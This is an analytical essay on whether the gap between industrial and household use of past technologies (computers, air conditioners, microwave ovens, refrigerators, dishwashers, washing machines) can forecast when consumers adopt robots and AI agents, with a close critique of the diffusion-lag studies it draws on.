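# Industrial deployment lags as a guide to when consumers get AI and robots

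## What is a deployment lag, and when is it a leading indicator?

A deployment lag is the number of years between two dates in the spread of a technology, such as the year firms first used a machine routinely and the year a similar machine went on sale for homes. Some machines have worked first in a laboratory, then in industry, and only later in households. If the gap between industry and home were reasonably steady, forecasters could use a robot's arrival in warehouses to estimate roughly when a similar one would be doing household chores. The same reasoning might apply to AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, but their starting point is less clear because chatbots reached the public before most firms had reorganised around them.

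Whether industrial deployment lags can help predict consumer adoption depends on how we measure the lags, and people tend to define them loosely. With loose definitions, we can defend saying either that the computer took forty years to reach the home or that it took eight years to catch on.

### Four dates and a curve

Demonstration is the first time a machine or program does the real task in front of observers, under conditions its makers choose. Industrial use is routine paid use by firms, including commercial services such as laundries, mines and warehouses. Pilots don't count, even successful ones. Household adoption needs two dates, the year the first product for homes is sold and the year a fifth of households have one, because a product can be on sale for decades before many people want it. A lag is the time between two of these four dates, and a lag figure is nearly meaningless unless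 both dates are named.

The reason for using a fifth is the usual shape of diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users over time. The number of users tends to follow a stretched S, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening once most of the people who will ever want the technology have it. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) gives two explanations. In the first, people differ in how much they would gain from the product, and each buys when the gain exceeds the cost. If most people's gains cluster around the average and the cost holds steady or falls, purchases bunch in the middle years. In the second, everyone would gain the same amount, but people hear about the product from neighbours who own it, so news spreads slowly while owners are few, then quickly once there are many, until no one is left to reach. The Bass model, a standard tool for forecasting sales, is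 of this second kind. Both explanations produce the same S, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve alone whether to watch price or word of mouth.

On the logistic curve, the textbook version of the S, growth speeds up most sharply when (3 − √3)/6, or about 21%, of eventual users have adopted. Hall puts this point at about 20%, and at about 15% for a curve built on the normal distribution. A fifth of households is therefore a fair marker, though still a convention, for when a product stops being an enthusiast's purchase. The formula gives a share of eventual adopters, so if only half of all homes will ever want the product, growth speeds up most sharply when about a tenth of homes have it.

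### The computer, dated several ways

People often cite the computer as a precedent for this kind of argument, as Bill Gates did when he compared factory robots with mainframes. The computer's history also shows how much the measured lag depends on which dates are chosen.

A public demonstration is easy to date, but real use may have begun earlier. John Mauchly and Presper Eckert unveiled ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator, at the University of Pennsylvania on February 14, 1946, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 14th*. Time reported that some fifty scientists and mathematicians watched it compute the path of a shell faster than the shell could fly. According to OUPblog's *This Day in World History*, scientists had already used ENIAC to test early hydrogen bomb designs in November 1945, about three months before the demonstration.

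First industrial use is harder to date. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, quoted on the LEO Computers Society's *Professor Paul Ceruzzi* page, lists three possible starting points for commercial computing: the delivery of the first UNIVAC in 1951, the delivery of a UNIVAC to General Electric in 1954, and LEO, a computer that the British caterer J. Lyons & Co. built for itself and had running in September 1951. The first UNIVAC doesn't meet the definition because it went to the US Census Bureau, which is not a firm. LEO does meet it, and its work at Lyons included payroll and valuations for the bakery division. ITPro's *First business computer LEO celebrates 60th birthday* dates LEO's first office job to November 17, 1951.

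General Electric's computer shows why the definition needs the word "routine". It arrived at the company's appliance factory in Louisville in January 1954, and Computerworld describes this as the first installation of an electronic computer at a US business. But General Electric had underestimated how hard it would be to fit the computer into its operations, and reports of the trouble alarmed other potential customers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*, the system was not fully operational until 1956. A forecaster who measured the lag from delivery would therefore start about two years too early.

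The programmer Mary Allen Wilkes had a LINC, a small laboratory computer, shipped to her parents' house in Baltimore and worked on it there in 1964 and 1965, according to the Leahy Center's *Pioneers in Tech* (2022). But nobody was selling the LINC for home use. In 1969 the department store Neiman-Marcus offered a Honeywell minicomputer in its Christmas catalogue as a "Kitchen Computer", at $10,600 with a cookbook, an apron and a two-week programming course. It sold none, according to the Computer History Museum's *Bytes for Bites*. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, argue that personal computers became technically possible in the 1960s, and they date the first commercial products to 1974, with the Mark-8 and the MCM-70. The better-known Altair 8800 followed in 1975.

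Sales crawled until 1982, when they passed 3 million, up 291% on the year before. Bayus and colleagues treat 1982 as the takeoff, the year in which a new product's sales turn from slow to fast growth. (They also write that only a few thousand units sold in each year from 1974 to 1981. That can't hold for the end of the period, since a 291% rise to 3 million implies something like 770,000 in 1981.)

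Sales figures don't show how many households had a computer, though. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, pointed out that nobody knew how many of the personal computers sold were in homes and how many in offices. When Census interviewers asked in October 1984, 8.2% of American households reported having a computer. That share rose to 15.0% in 1989, 22.8% in 1993 and 36.6% in 1997, according to Newburger (1999), in *Computer Use in the United States*. It therefore passed one-fifth between 1989 and 1993, and a straight line between the two surveys puts the date in 1992. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger 2001) found that half of households had a computer by August 2000.

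| From | To | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (ENIAC, 1946) | Industrial use in Britain (LEO, 1951) | 5 |
| Demonstration (ENIAC, 1946) | Industrial use in the US (General Electric, 1956) | 10 |
| Industrial use in Britain (1951) | First product sold for homes (1974) | 23 |
| Industrial use in the US (1956) | First product sold for homes (1974) | 18 |
| First product sold for homes (1974) | Takeoff in sales (1982) | 8 |
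| First product sold for homes (1974) | A fifth of US households (about 1992) | 18 |
| Industrial use in Britain (1951) | A fifth of US households (about 1992) | 41 |

Much of the 41-year lag comes from comparing one caterer's machine at the start with nearly 20 million households at the end. The lag is much shorter when we compare shares of adults. In October 1984, 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work, and the share of adults with a computer at home reached a similar level, 25.6%, nine years later in 1993. If we count only adults who used the computer at home, the gap is closer to twelve years, based on Newburger's figures.

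### Owning and using

The difference between nine years and twelve arises because the number of adopters and how much they use the technology are separate quantities. About 15 million American adults had a computer at home in 1984, and Kominski found that only 53.3% of them used it, typically on two or three days a week. By 1997 the share who used it had risen to 70.9%. Ownership also spread over this period, and a count of households with computers measures only that change.

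The S-curve also fits the number of adopters better than it fits how much they use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, finds that technologies stop following the logistic pattern once the data include intensity of use. The one-fifth threshold is based on the logistic curve, so it makes sense for ownership but not as a measure of how much a technology matters in daily life.

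The uses of computers also changed as they moved from businesses to homes. Lyons ran bakery valuations and General Electric ran payroll. Among adults with a home computer in 1984, 59% reported learning to use it, 45% playing video games and 40% keeping household records. Thirty years of payroll computing gave little indication of why families would want a computer.

### Three conditions

A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the thing being forecast, with a gap steady enough to improve the forecast. Economists have long used such indicators to anticipate turns in the business cycle. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, chooses them. The OECD aims for an average lead of six to nine months with little variation, and it prefers indicators that catch turns in the economy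 without giving false signals. Its statisticians also want an economic reason for the link, not just a past correlation.

Business-cycle forecasters can check a single indicator against many turning points in the economy. But a technology enters industry once and homes once, so a forecaster who studies deployment lags can judge whether the lag is steady only by comparing different technologies. That requires first choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar to the present one.

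With that adjustment, the OECD's tests translate into three conditions for industrial use to work as a leading indicator of household adoption.

Industrial adoption is a leading indicator only if it comes before home adoption. If homes and firms adopt a product in the same year, industrial use gives no warning, and if homes adopt it first, a forecaster who watches factories will miss it. This condition can be hard to check because the answer can depend on how the technology is defined. Firms had computers more than two decades before homes did, but according to Kominski, the first buyers of *microcomputers* in the 1970s were mainly electronics hobbyists. Whether industry came first therefore depends on whether the microcomputer counts as a separate technology, and the data don't settle that.

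The gap also has to be similar from case to case. Bayus and colleagues list 30 new American markets with the years from first sale to the eve of takeoff, which range from 2 for the compact disc player to 37 for the electric blanket. By their dates, the mean is about 14 years, the median 10 and the standard deviation nearly 10. The spread is wide even among kitchen machines, since the home freezer took 4 years and the dishwasher 30. Later growth varies as well. Hall notes that the clothes washer needed over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, and the video recorder fewer than 10. These figures cover only the period after a product goes on sale. The whole gap from industry to home could still vary less than this last part, but only if products that were slower to reach the shops tended to sell faster once there.

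Finally, industrial deployment is a good leading indicator only if products that succeed in industry rarely fail to reach households. The turbojet engine, which is on the same list of 30 markets, took off within about three years of its commercial launch in 1948, but households do not buy turbojets. Treating every industrial success as a sign of a coming home product would produce many false alarms. Counting them would require a record of the industrial machines that never reached homes, and product histories are a poor source for one. All 30 of these markets took off, because the study measures the time before takeoff. Estimating from successes alone, because nobody recorded the failures, is survivorship bias, and it makes household adoption look more certain than it is.

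Failures are also hard to tell from delays. In 1970, nineteen years after LEO's first office job, a fair-minded observer could have counted the computer as a failure, like the turbojet. The only correct entry for its lag at that point was "more than nineteen years". Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that it has not yet ended and only its minimum length is known.

The conditions can fail separately, with different effects on the forecast. If industry reliably comes first and homes nearly always follow, but the interval varies widely, industrial use is good evidence that households will adopt a machine and almost no evidence of when. If the interval is steady but many machines never reach homes, a forecaster can estimate the date of household adoption only by assuming that it will happen.

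### What an industrial deployment might predict

People who cite a deployment lag often confuse three predictions: that a capability exists, that someone will sell a home product based on it, and that households will buy that product.

Industrial use is strong evidence for the capability, and better evidence than a demonstration, because firms need the machine to work on ordinary days and at a price they will pay. But it shows the capability only under the firm's conditions. General Electric's success with its UNIVAC in 1956 showed that a computer could run a payroll there, but not that one could fit in a house, since the machine weighed 30 tons and its processor was the size of a large room.

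The evidence for the second prediction is weaker, because a company must also decide that a home version is worth making. The evidence for the third is weaker still, because a home product may not sell. Neiman-Marcus offered a working computer in its catalogue in 1969 and found no buyers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all successful industrial machines led to a home product, and half of those products reached a fifth of households. A successful industrial machine would then have a one-in-four chance of reaching a fifth of households. A lag measured to the first home product therefore can't stand in for one measured to wide ownership. For the computer, wide ownership came eighteen years after the first home product.

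## How long have new technologies taken to reach wide use?

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) compared thirteen technologies in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* and found a median of 18 years between first sale and wide use. The computer also took 18 years to go from the first product for homes to a fifth of households. The median time from laboratory prototype to first sale was 18 years as well, and the median from prototype to wide use was 32. Totals ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car, so the median alone is a poor guide to any single technology.

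### From prototype to a fifth of the peak

Gross and colleagues wanted to know how soon a new low-carbon technology could substantially reduce emissions. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype, which is close to a demonstration, until the number in use first reached 20% of the highest number on record. For power stations, they counted generating capacity instead of the number of units, and "first sale" means the first commercial plant to supply the grid.

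| Technology and market | Prototype | First sale | 20% of peak | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Gas turbine power station (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
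| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| LED light (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | more than 24 |
| Cash machine and card (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |

The car's 69-year lag surprised the researchers, because Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The lag is so long because the researchers define wide use as a fifth of the peak number. The US had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, more than in any earlier year on record, and it passed a fifth of that number in 1954. Population growth and rising incomes kept raising the peak, which moved the date of "wide use" later. Products that families end up buying more than one of reach a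 fifth of their peak later than they reach a fifth of households.

Gross and colleagues list LED lights as taking 24 years to reach wide use, but LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, so they hadn't reached it yet. If we count LEDs as unfinished, the median for all thirteen technologies is between 32 and 39 years, depending on how long LEDs eventually take. The corrected median still has survivorship bias because the researchers deliberately left out failed technologies.

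Across the twelve technologies that reached wide use, the time from prototype to first sale had almost no correlation with the time they then took to spread. The correlation is about −0.14, or 0.13 if we start the gas turbine's British market in 1975, when a European restriction on burning gas for power began to hold it back. The compact fluorescent bulb went on sale five years after its prototype and then took 27 years to spread, while solar power took 37 years to go on sale and then 18 to spread.

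None of these dates marks the first routine use by firms. The totals for the consumer products include the lag from industry to home, but the study doesn't measure that lag separately.

### Arrival in a country

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), gives a much larger set of estimates for a different measure, the adoption lag. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, from cotton spindles to 4G phone networks. The average lag is 41 years and the median is 36.

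Those figures look similar to the 32 years above, but here the lag ends when a technology arrives in a country. Usually nobody recorded that date, so Fink and colleagues infer it, using a method from Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. The method relies on the shape of each country's growth curve. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, give a simplified version:

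y = a + bt + c ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, measured for example in tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours. The year of invention is v, and D is the adoption lag. The term a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, and b is steady growth. The logarithm at the end adds c/(t − v − D) to the growth rate, which is c divided by the years since arrival. Ten years after arrival the extra growth is c/10 a year, and after fifty years it is c/50. The technology probably arrived recently if its growth in a country is still slowing sharply, and long ago if its growth settled down long ago.

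Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from American data, assume that they hold in every country, and solve for each country's lag after adjusting for income. They date steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimate that they arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan used merchant ships more heavily than Argentina did, but its estimated arrival is later because its curve was steeper.

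This procedure doesn't measure what households own. The electricity figures count all the power a country generates, whoever uses it, and the lag ends when a technology arrives, even if hardly anyone has it yet. Lags measured this way can be much shorter than those measured to wider use. Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone to 1973 and find an average lag of 14 years across 71 countries. Gross and colleagues found that in the US alone, the mobile phone took 29 years to go from a prototype to a fifth of its peak. For the car, the two figures are 39 and 69 years.

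The estimates are also fragile. Once a technology has been in a country for decades, the extra growth barely changes from year to year, so the method works poorly when records start late. Both Comin and Hobijn and Fink and colleagues dropped estimates that were too imprecise or that put arrival more than ten years before the invention. That left Comin and Hobijn with 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues with 1,275 of 2,233. The choice of sample and method matters less for the overall average. Comin and Hobijn's draft gives 47 years for 15 technologies, the version published in 2010 gives 45, and Comin and Mestieri get 44 for 25 technologies.

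### Are the lags shrinking?

These studies seem to support the common view that technologies spread faster than they used to. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and that this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. They add that this can't go on forever. The personal computer took about 15 years to arrive in the typical country, so if the lag kept shrinking at the same rate, it would reach zero for technologies invented only 35 years after the personal computer.

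Fink and colleagues write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, but their detailed results don't support the 15-year figure. Only two of their technologies date from after 2000, 3G networks with an average lag of 7 years and 4G with 2 years. Fifteen is closer to the average for all their technologies since 1950, which is about 16.5 years.

A bigger difficulty is truncation, because a technology invented in 2005 can't show a lag above 21 years in 2026. If it will take 40 years, it is missing from any list of completed lags. Suppose that half of all technologies take 15 years and half take 40, and that this has never changed. A researcher who averages completed lags in 2026 will get 27.5 years for inventions from 1950 and 15 years for inventions from 2005, so the lag will seem to have almost halved.

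Newer products look faster in Gross and colleagues' sample, but the comparison is biased because the data end around 2016. A technology from 1988 could show a lag of at most 28 years, which is less than the median for the whole sample. Gross and colleagues point out a second bias in the same direction. When a product is still spreading, nobody knows its eventual peak. A fifth of today's number is less than a fifth of that peak, so using today's number makes the product seem to reach wide use too early.

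For the newest technologies in the WIPO paper, the 2023 cutoff in the data seems to matter less than the choice of starting dates. 4G dates from 2009, so it could have shown a lag of up to 14 years, but nearly all the estimates are 4 years or less. Fink and colleagues date each mobile network from its public launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973. The lags for mobile networks therefore leave out the years of development before launch.

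Some of the estimated lags also seem to depend on when records begin. Electric car records begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the estimated lag across 21 countries averages 37 years, with a standard deviation of only one year. The median lags for 2G and 4G networks imply adoption in 2000 and 2012, which are also the first years of their records. It seems unlikely that so many countries got these technologies just as the data began. If statisticians now start counting sooner after a launch than they once did, lags will appear to shrink even if adoption is no faster.

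These problems are worst for inventions after 1990, where Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by 5.7% with each later year of invention. All three technologies in that group are mobile networks. The trend for inventions before 1990 is more believable, because most of them have existed for many decades, long enough for a long lag to be observed. Their lags fell by 0.92% a year worldwide and 0.57% in advanced economies. At the rate for advanced economies, a technology invented 20 years later would have a lag about 11% shorter, which would take about three years off a 30-year lag. That is small compared with the differences between technologies.

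The best evidence on households comes from Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*. They tracked ownership of 15 consumer durables in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010, 848 series in all, and measured how long ownership took to rise from 1% of households to 10% and to 50%. They started at 1% because launch dates are unreliable. Three earlier studies of microwave ovens in the US had used launch dates that differed by as much as 11 years.

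They dealt with truncation by using hazard rates rather than completed times. For each year, they took the products that had not yet reached 10% of households in a country and calculated what share of them got there that year. A slow product stays in the calculation and lowers the rate every year until it reaches 10%, even if it never does. In India, for example, they never observed a product going from 1% to 50% of households, so an average of completed times would leave India out. The hazard rate includes India because it counts each year in which a product there fell short.

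Some acceleration remains under this analysis, mostly after 2000 and more clearly in the rise to 50% than in the rise to 10%, but the evidence is mixed. Products tend to spread faster as they move up the S-curve, and in the simplest models the acceleration to 10% disappeared once Sood and Van den Bulte accounted for the time since each product had reached 1%. When they grouped products by the year in which they reached 1%, they found little sign that later groups spread faster. Their data begin only once a product is in some homes, so the data can't be used to tell whether the wait between industrial use and the first home product has changed.

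A forecaster can reasonably expect a new home product to spread somewhat faster than one from the 1980s did, but has much less reason to assume that a lag of decades has shrunk to a few years.

### Differences between types of product

The type of technology makes a large difference. Fink and colleagues estimate that differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags when considered alone, and differences between countries for about 28%. Some of the first figure reflects the age of the technologies, but even inventions from the same year can differ widely. The personal computer and the electric car both date from 1973 in the data, but their average lags are 14 and 37 years, respectively. The electric car figure is subject to the problem with records described above.

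Gross and colleagues found that electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years to reach wide use, while consumer and other end-use products took 27. They suggest that power stations are slower partly because they last for decades, which gives their owners less reason to replace them. Within the end-use group, replacements for existing products took a median of 27 years and new kinds of product took 35.5. The LCD television took less than half as long as the cathode-ray television, which had to create its own market.

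That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it includes only four new kinds of product. The cash machine took 22 years and the video recorder 27, no longer than the typical replacement. The car and the cathode-ray television account for the whole difference. They are also the two oldest technologies in the sample, so their slowness could be due to their age just as easily as to their being new kinds of product.

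How fast a product spreads also seems to depend on its purpose. Tellis, Stremersch and Yin (2003), in *The International Takeoff of New Products*, found that entertainment products in Europe took off about four times faster than kitchen and laundry appliances. Takeoff comes much earlier than wide ownership, so this ratio may not hold for the whole period before a product is widely owned. For a later stage of growth, Sood and Van den Bulte found that rising incomes were associated with faster growth for electronics in some of their models, but seemed to have little or no effect on household appliances. They suggest that people may prefer to spend extra income on things that others can see.

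These categories can suggest different takeoff speeds for the same machine. A laundry robot serves the same purpose as a household appliance, which suggests a slow takeoff. But it might also replace a machine people already own and plug into the same socket, which suggests a faster one. The forecast depends heavily on which similarity the forecaster thinks matters more, and thirteen technologies are too few to settle that question.

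## Did home appliances follow commercial machines?

Appliance histories can be used to measure the time between routine use by firms and the first product for homes, which those studies leave out. Five common appliances were in commercial use before companies sold a comparable machine designed for the home: air conditioning in printing plants, microwave ovens in restaurants, mechanical refrigeration in breweries, dishwashers in hotels and powered washing machines in steam laundries. The gaps ranged from 8 years to at least 33, with a median of 28 to 30.

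| Appliance | First industrial use | First home product | A fifth of US households | Years from industry to first home product | Years from first home product to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 1902 | 1932 | about 1963 | 30 | 31 |
| Microwave oven | 1947 | 1955 | by 1986 | 8 | at most 31 |
| Refrigerator | by 1880 | 1913 | about 1934 | at least 33 | 21 |
| Dishwasher | 1893 | 1914 | about 1969 | 21 | 55 |
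| Washing machine | by 1880 | 1908 | about 1929 | at least 28 | 21 |

The two entries of "by 1880" are deliberately late because the first year of routine use is hard to pin down in either trade. Breweries had refrigerating machines by then, and steam laundries had powered washers. The gaps for these two entries are therefore minimums. This hardly affects the median, which is 28 years (the washing machine) if both trades started in 1880 and 30 years (the air conditioner) if they started decades earlier.

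Appliances that took a long time to reach the home market didn't always sell quickly once they did. Refrigerators spread fairly fast after a long delay, but dishwashers took 21 years to reach the home market and another 55 to reach a fifth of homes.

### Air conditioners

In 1902, Willis Carrier equipped a Brooklyn printing plant with what American Heritage describes as the first real air-conditioning apparatus. Naval engineers had cooled a White House room in 1881, but their device used more than four tons of ice a day.

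The first home air conditioner is harder to date. *The Northeast warmed up to air conditioning* (2021) puts the first residential installation in 1914, but it cost the equivalent of $269,000 to $1.3 million today, which made it more like a building project than a consumer product. In 1929 Frigidaire, a division of General Motors, released a room cooler that looked like a radio cabinet, but according to Financial History (2026), the company designed it for offices, banks and restaurants. The best candidate is a windowsill unit that the engineers H. H. Schultz and J. Q. Sherman patented in 1932. ASME's *5 Cool Ways Air Conditioning Changed the World* dates the same invention to 1931 and says it was too expensive for wide adoption.

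Businesses kept buying in the meantime, and by 1936, 76% of Chicago's cinemas had air conditioning. Yet Financial History reports that at the end of 1941 none of the dozen companies in the industry had a practical, affordable machine for a typical home, and wartime controls then restricted production. After the war, the engineer Henry Galson designed a cheaper window unit for the manufacturer Fedders. Homeowners bought 48,000 window units in 1946, and companies sold a million in 1953.

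Census figures in *The Residential Demand for Energy* (Verleger and Iascone, 1977) imply that 12.4% of American homes had some air conditioning in 1960 and 35.7% in 1970. If the share rose steadily, it passed a fifth in 1963, 61 years after the printing plant.

But offices also adopted air conditioning slowly. About 16% of office buildings had it in 1951 and about 30% in 1955, so they passed 20% in about 1952. Homes reached that share just 11 years later. As with the computer, most of the long lag comes from comparing one early machine with millions of households.

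### Microwave ovens

The microwave oven had the shortest gap of the five, but its first home version failed commercially. The electronics company Raytheon tested a prototype in a Boston restaurant. It stood almost 2 metres tall and weighed about 340 kilograms, according to IEEE Spectrum. The company began selling its Radarange the following year, in 1947 according to *The Massive Microwave Oven and Other Home Appliance Firsts* (Harvey, 2026). Restaurants bought it in small numbers, and some commercial kitchens used it to dry potato chips or roast coffee beans.

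A home microwave oven followed in 1955. IEEE Spectrum credits it to Raytheon, while Gantz, in *Amana Radarange*, credits the stove maker Tappan. Both could be right, since MIT Technology Review describes a licensing agreement between the two companies. Few people bought the oven, which cost $1,295, needed a 220-volt supply and was about as large as an electric stove.

In 1967 Amana, an appliance company that Raytheon had acquired, introduced a countertop oven for $495. Adjusted for inflation, that was about 70% less than the price in 1955. The oven was about 40 centimetres tall and ran on an ordinary 115-volt supply. Gantz attributes the smaller size to a compact electron tube that Japanese engineers developed in 1964. In 1968 tests by Walter Reed Hospital confirmed that the ovens leaked microwaves, and federal standards addressed the leakage in 1971.

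According to The Saturday Evening Post (2017), 25% of US households owned a microwave oven in 1986, so ownership had passed a fifth by then. It probably passed a fifth some years earlier, because microwave ovens were already outselling gas ovens in 1975, according to The Henry Ford's *Amana Radarange Microwave Oven, 1975*.

### Refrigerators

Fred Wolf's 1913 electric refrigerator used sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas, as its refrigerant. A leak in a kitchen endangered a family rather than the trained staff of a brewery. The safer refrigerant Freon was on the market by 1930, when Carrier used it in a room cooler.

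Homes also needed electricity. *Inventing the dishwasher*, published by Works in Progress, reports that fewer than a tenth of American homes had it around 1900 and more than half did by 1925. In 1920, only 1% of American families had a mechanical refrigerator, while 48% had one cooled by ice, according to econlife (2014).

The icebox may have helped the refrigerator spread. Scott (2020), in *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*, points out that the refrigerator did broadly the same job, so families barely had to change their routines. The ice trade was also slow to organise against it. Only 1% of homes with electricity had a refrigerator in 1925, but half of American households had one by 1938, according to The Daily Beast, which cites the economic historians Sue Bowden and Avner Offer.

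The year when a fifth of households were owners has to be estimated from a curve between those two points. On a logistic curve, the ratio of owners to non-owners grows by the same factor every year. It rose from 1:99 in 1925 to 1:1 in 1938, a 99-fold increase in 13 years. When a fifth of households are owners, the ratio is 1:4. At that rate of growth, going from 1:4 to 1:1 takes just under four years, so ownership reached a fifth in about 1934. A straight line would give 1930, which is almost certainly too early because growth on an S-curve is still speeding up at this stage.

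These dates are for the United States. By Bowden and Offer's figures, Britain reached half of households about thirty years later, although British firms had access to the same technology. A forecaster applying an appliance lag to another country would have to add a second, unrelated lag.

### Dishwashers

Josephine Cochrane, who patented her dishwasher in 1886, meant it for women running households, but her customers turned out to be restaurants and hotels. By 1893, restaurants at the Chicago World's Fair were using her machines, and many of the new hotels nearby had installed them. 1893 is therefore a safe date for routine commercial use, though she probably won her first hotel orders a few years earlier.

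Cochrane tried to sell her dishwashers to households in the nineteenth century. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Early Electric Dishwasher* quotes her complaint that a woman had not learned "to think of her time and comfort as worth money". Price may have mattered more than attitude. In 1911 her machines listed at $350, about $12,000 today, a cost that a hotel could spread over thousands of dishes.

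Her company brought out a smaller machine for homes in 1914, but it sold poorly, partly because home water heaters were too small, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A machine to wash dishes*. Other firms also struggled. The Hydro-Electric Manufacturing Company of Milwaukee was set up in 1924 to make household dishwashers. It moved to larger premises two years later because business was growing, but its directors voted to dissolve it in 1937.

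Smithsonian Magazine dates the dishwasher's popularity to the 1950s and attributes it to more hot water in homes, better detergents and changing attitudes to housework. According to the Wisconsin account, manufacturers also began to sell modular cabinets and counters with a space for each appliance. Even so, only about 7% of homes had a dishwasher in 1960, and 14% of families had one in 1965. *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* gives 37% for 1980. If ownership rose steadily between 1965 and 1980, it would have passed 20% in 1969.

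Forecasting adoption from a single obstacle is risky, as the dishwasher shows. By the 1960s, electricity was close to universal and dishwashers had been on sale for about fifty years, but most families still washed dishes by hand.

### Washing machines

Washing machines are the hardest case, because the commercial version competed with the home version for decades. Inventors developed hand-powered washers in the second half of the nineteenth century, and Scott dates the electric washing machine to around 1908. By then many middle-class families sent their washing to a laundress or a power laundry, so they would have had to bring the job back into the home to use the new machine.

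Laundries fought to keep their customers. Their trade association began a four-year, $4 million advertising campaign in 1925 and raised the budget to $6 million the next year. Washing machine salesmen told customers that laundries ruined clothes, and laundries replied with stories about injuries from powered wringers. Scott estimates that about nine million American families used a power laundry in 1928. About 5.7 million homes had an electric washer in January 1929.

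The United States had roughly 30 million households at the time, so about 19% of them owned an electric washer. Manufacturers sold another 956,000 machines in 1929, which probably raised ownership above 20%.

Price doesn't explain why washers grew slowly, because refrigerators overtook them in 1940 even though the average refrigerator cost more than twice as much. Scott's main explanation is that washers removed most of the hard work but didn't save much time. Someone still had to stay nearby and feed wet clothes through a wringer between stages, while a laundry did the whole job.

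Space also affected whether families had washers, because the rinse tubs beside a washer could triple the room it needed. Among New England families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500 in the mid-1930s, 64% in small cities had a powered washer, compared with 8% in the largest cities. In the South, where white families could hire Black laundresses at very low wages, 36% of urban families had a washing machine in 1947, compared with 61% of urban families nationally.

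The automatic washer eliminated wringing, but manufacturers were slow to make one. Two inventors developed one in 1935 but had to get backing from Bendix, an aviation company, which introduced the machine in 1937. Maytag, long the market leader, followed in 1949. Home washing overtook commercial laundries in the 1950s, more than twenty years after a fifth of households had a washing machine.

### How much the dates matter

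Published dates for these appliances differ by a few years, but the differences mostly cancel out. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) lists launch years for 32 consumer products, defined as the years when substantial sales records begin. It dates the washing machine to 1910, the dishwasher to 1912 and the room air conditioner to 1933, and matches the table above on the other two. With these dates, the median gap becomes 30 or 31 years.

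Bayus and colleagues date the clothes washer market from 1921 and the home microwave market from 1970. The washer date can't be the year of first sale, because 8% of American families already had a washing machine in 1920, according to econlife. It may be the first year with usable data.

The choice of what counts as a home product matters far more. If any attempt to sell to a household is enough, the 1914 air-conditioning system, Cochrane's early sales efforts and the hand-powered washers all count. The gaps for the dishwasher and the washing machine then almost disappear, and the median falls to 8 years.

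If we count only products that an ordinary family might reasonably have wanted, the dates become 1946 for the window air conditioner, 1967 for the countertop microwave, 1949 for the first KitchenAid dishwasher and 1937 for the automatic washer. Even with the refrigerator left at 1913, the median lag rises to at least 44 years.

All three medians are based on the same five machines, and three of those sold poorly for a decade or more after the first home product the table lists for them.

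The ownership figures have a similar problem, because older surveys often counted only homes with electricity. In 1925, 24% of wired homes had a washing machine, but only a little over half of homes were wired, so the share of all households was closer to an eighth. The difference had faded by 1960, when nearly every home had electricity, but it can distort long historical charts. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), a widely available set of these series, combines census figures from 1992 onwards with older academic estimates for most kitchen and laundry appliances.

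### Machines that broke the order

These five appliances were chosen because they succeeded in both businesses and homes, so they can't show how often a home product has a commercial ancestor. Many home products have none. Kohli and colleagues give 1963 as the year the electric carving knife was both invented and launched. By their dates, the trash compactor and the vacuum cleaner each went from patent to market in a year. None of the three had time for a long period of industrial use first.

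Television is a more important exception, because it spread faster than any of the five. The Economic Report of the President's *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-59* (1960) shows that the share of wired homes with a television rose from 2.9% at the end of 1948 to 26.4% at the end of 1950. Air conditioners, which had been used commercially for decades, were in 12.8% of wired homes at the end of 1959.

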